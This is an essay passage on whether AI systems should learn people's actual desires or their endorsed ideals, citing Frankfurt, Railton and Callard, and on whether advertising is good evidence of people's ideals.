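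Learning actual desires shows respect for how people live. Someone who says they ought to read more, but spends contented evenings watching television, may not need an assistant that keeps recommending novels. Ideals often come from parents, doctors or a social class that the person is trying to join, and a system that serves those ideals can end up nagging people to do what others want. Actual desires are also easier to check, because predictions about what someone will do can be tested against what they do. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on choices made under ordinary conditions. If people spend hours a day on feeds that engineers have tuned to hold their attention, those conditions may be common, but choices made under them are poor evidence of what anyone wants.

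Harry Frankfurt made an influential case for the other side in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He described an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their desires, and that the addict identifies with the wish to resist. On this view, a learner that recorded only the drug-taking would miss that wish. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so something else must give it authority. A teenager who wishes to stop wanting to draw because friends make fun of it also has a desire about a desire.

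Peter Railton answered in *Moral Realism* (1986) that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want them to want. His example is a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that dehydration is the cause. The informed traveller would want the actual one to want water. This handles the teenager's case better, since knowing more about friends and drawing might remove the wish to conform. But a learner can't observe the informed self, so it would have to guess what that self would want, and the guess would depend heavily on the learner's own assumptions. The philosopher David Sobel doubted that one person could fully grasp what it is like to live many different lives and then compare them fairly.

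Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) raises a different difficulty. Someone who takes a course to learn to love classical music doesn't love it yet and can't say exactly what there is to love. Their past choices show little interest in symphonies, and reflection won't give them an appreciation they haven't yet acquired. An AI system that relied on either their choices or their reflection would probably treat the course as a mistake. To serve such a person, the system would have to support a value that is still forming, without deciding for them what it should become.

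Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that an AI system with a particular job should be aligned with the standards appropriate to that job, and a general assistant with those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences of any kind. On this view, a rater who picks the better of two answers is judging whether it is a good answer of its kind, not revealing a personal desire. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the usual training fixes these judgments when they are collected, while people and their circumstances keep changing.

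The argument makes the dispute less pressing, because a good assistant needn't decide whether the gym member's true self is the one who stays at home. It could tell the member how often people on that contract go, and ask what the member hopes for. But it would need accurate information about both attendance and hopes to do that well, so changing the target doesn't remove the need to learn what people want. It seems best for a system to learn actual desires and endorsed ideals separately. A forecast of demand for gym equipment should use actual desires, and advice to someone who has asked for help changing a habit should give more weight to endorsed ideals.

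### Whether aspirational media reveal ideals

Even if ideals matter, aspirational media may not be good evidence of them, because a seller picked the ideal, as with the gym poster, and the audience may not endorse it. In Frankfurt's terms, an advertisement can make someone crave a flat stomach even though they wish they cared less about their looks. Railton's test is even harder for an advertisement to pass, because an informed buyer of an off-road car would know how rarely they would drive it off the road.

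On the other hand, many people would endorse some advertised ideals on reflection, such as being healthy, seeing more of their family or learning to play an instrument. A commercial motive doesn't make these ideals false. Callard's account even allows that an advertisement can do some good. A glamorous photograph might lead someone to buy a guitar. If, after a year of practice, they care about music for reasons unrelated to the photograph, the ideal is their own, even though a seller suggested it.

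So a learner shouldn't accept or reject advertised ideals as a group. The more serious problem is that advertising skews their proportions because, as Pollay argued, advertisers favour values that suit a product. Here too, a small random sample could calibrate the large biased source. Researchers could show people a list of ideals, some common in advertising and some rare, with the time and money each would require, and ask which they would want to live by. Asking the same people again a year later would help separate lasting ideals from passing enthusiasm.

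Researchers could still mistake the influence of advertising for endorsement in such a survey, since respondents would have seen advertisements all their lives. To check, they could explain to half the respondents how companies had promoted each ideal, and see whether that half endorsed it less often than the other half.
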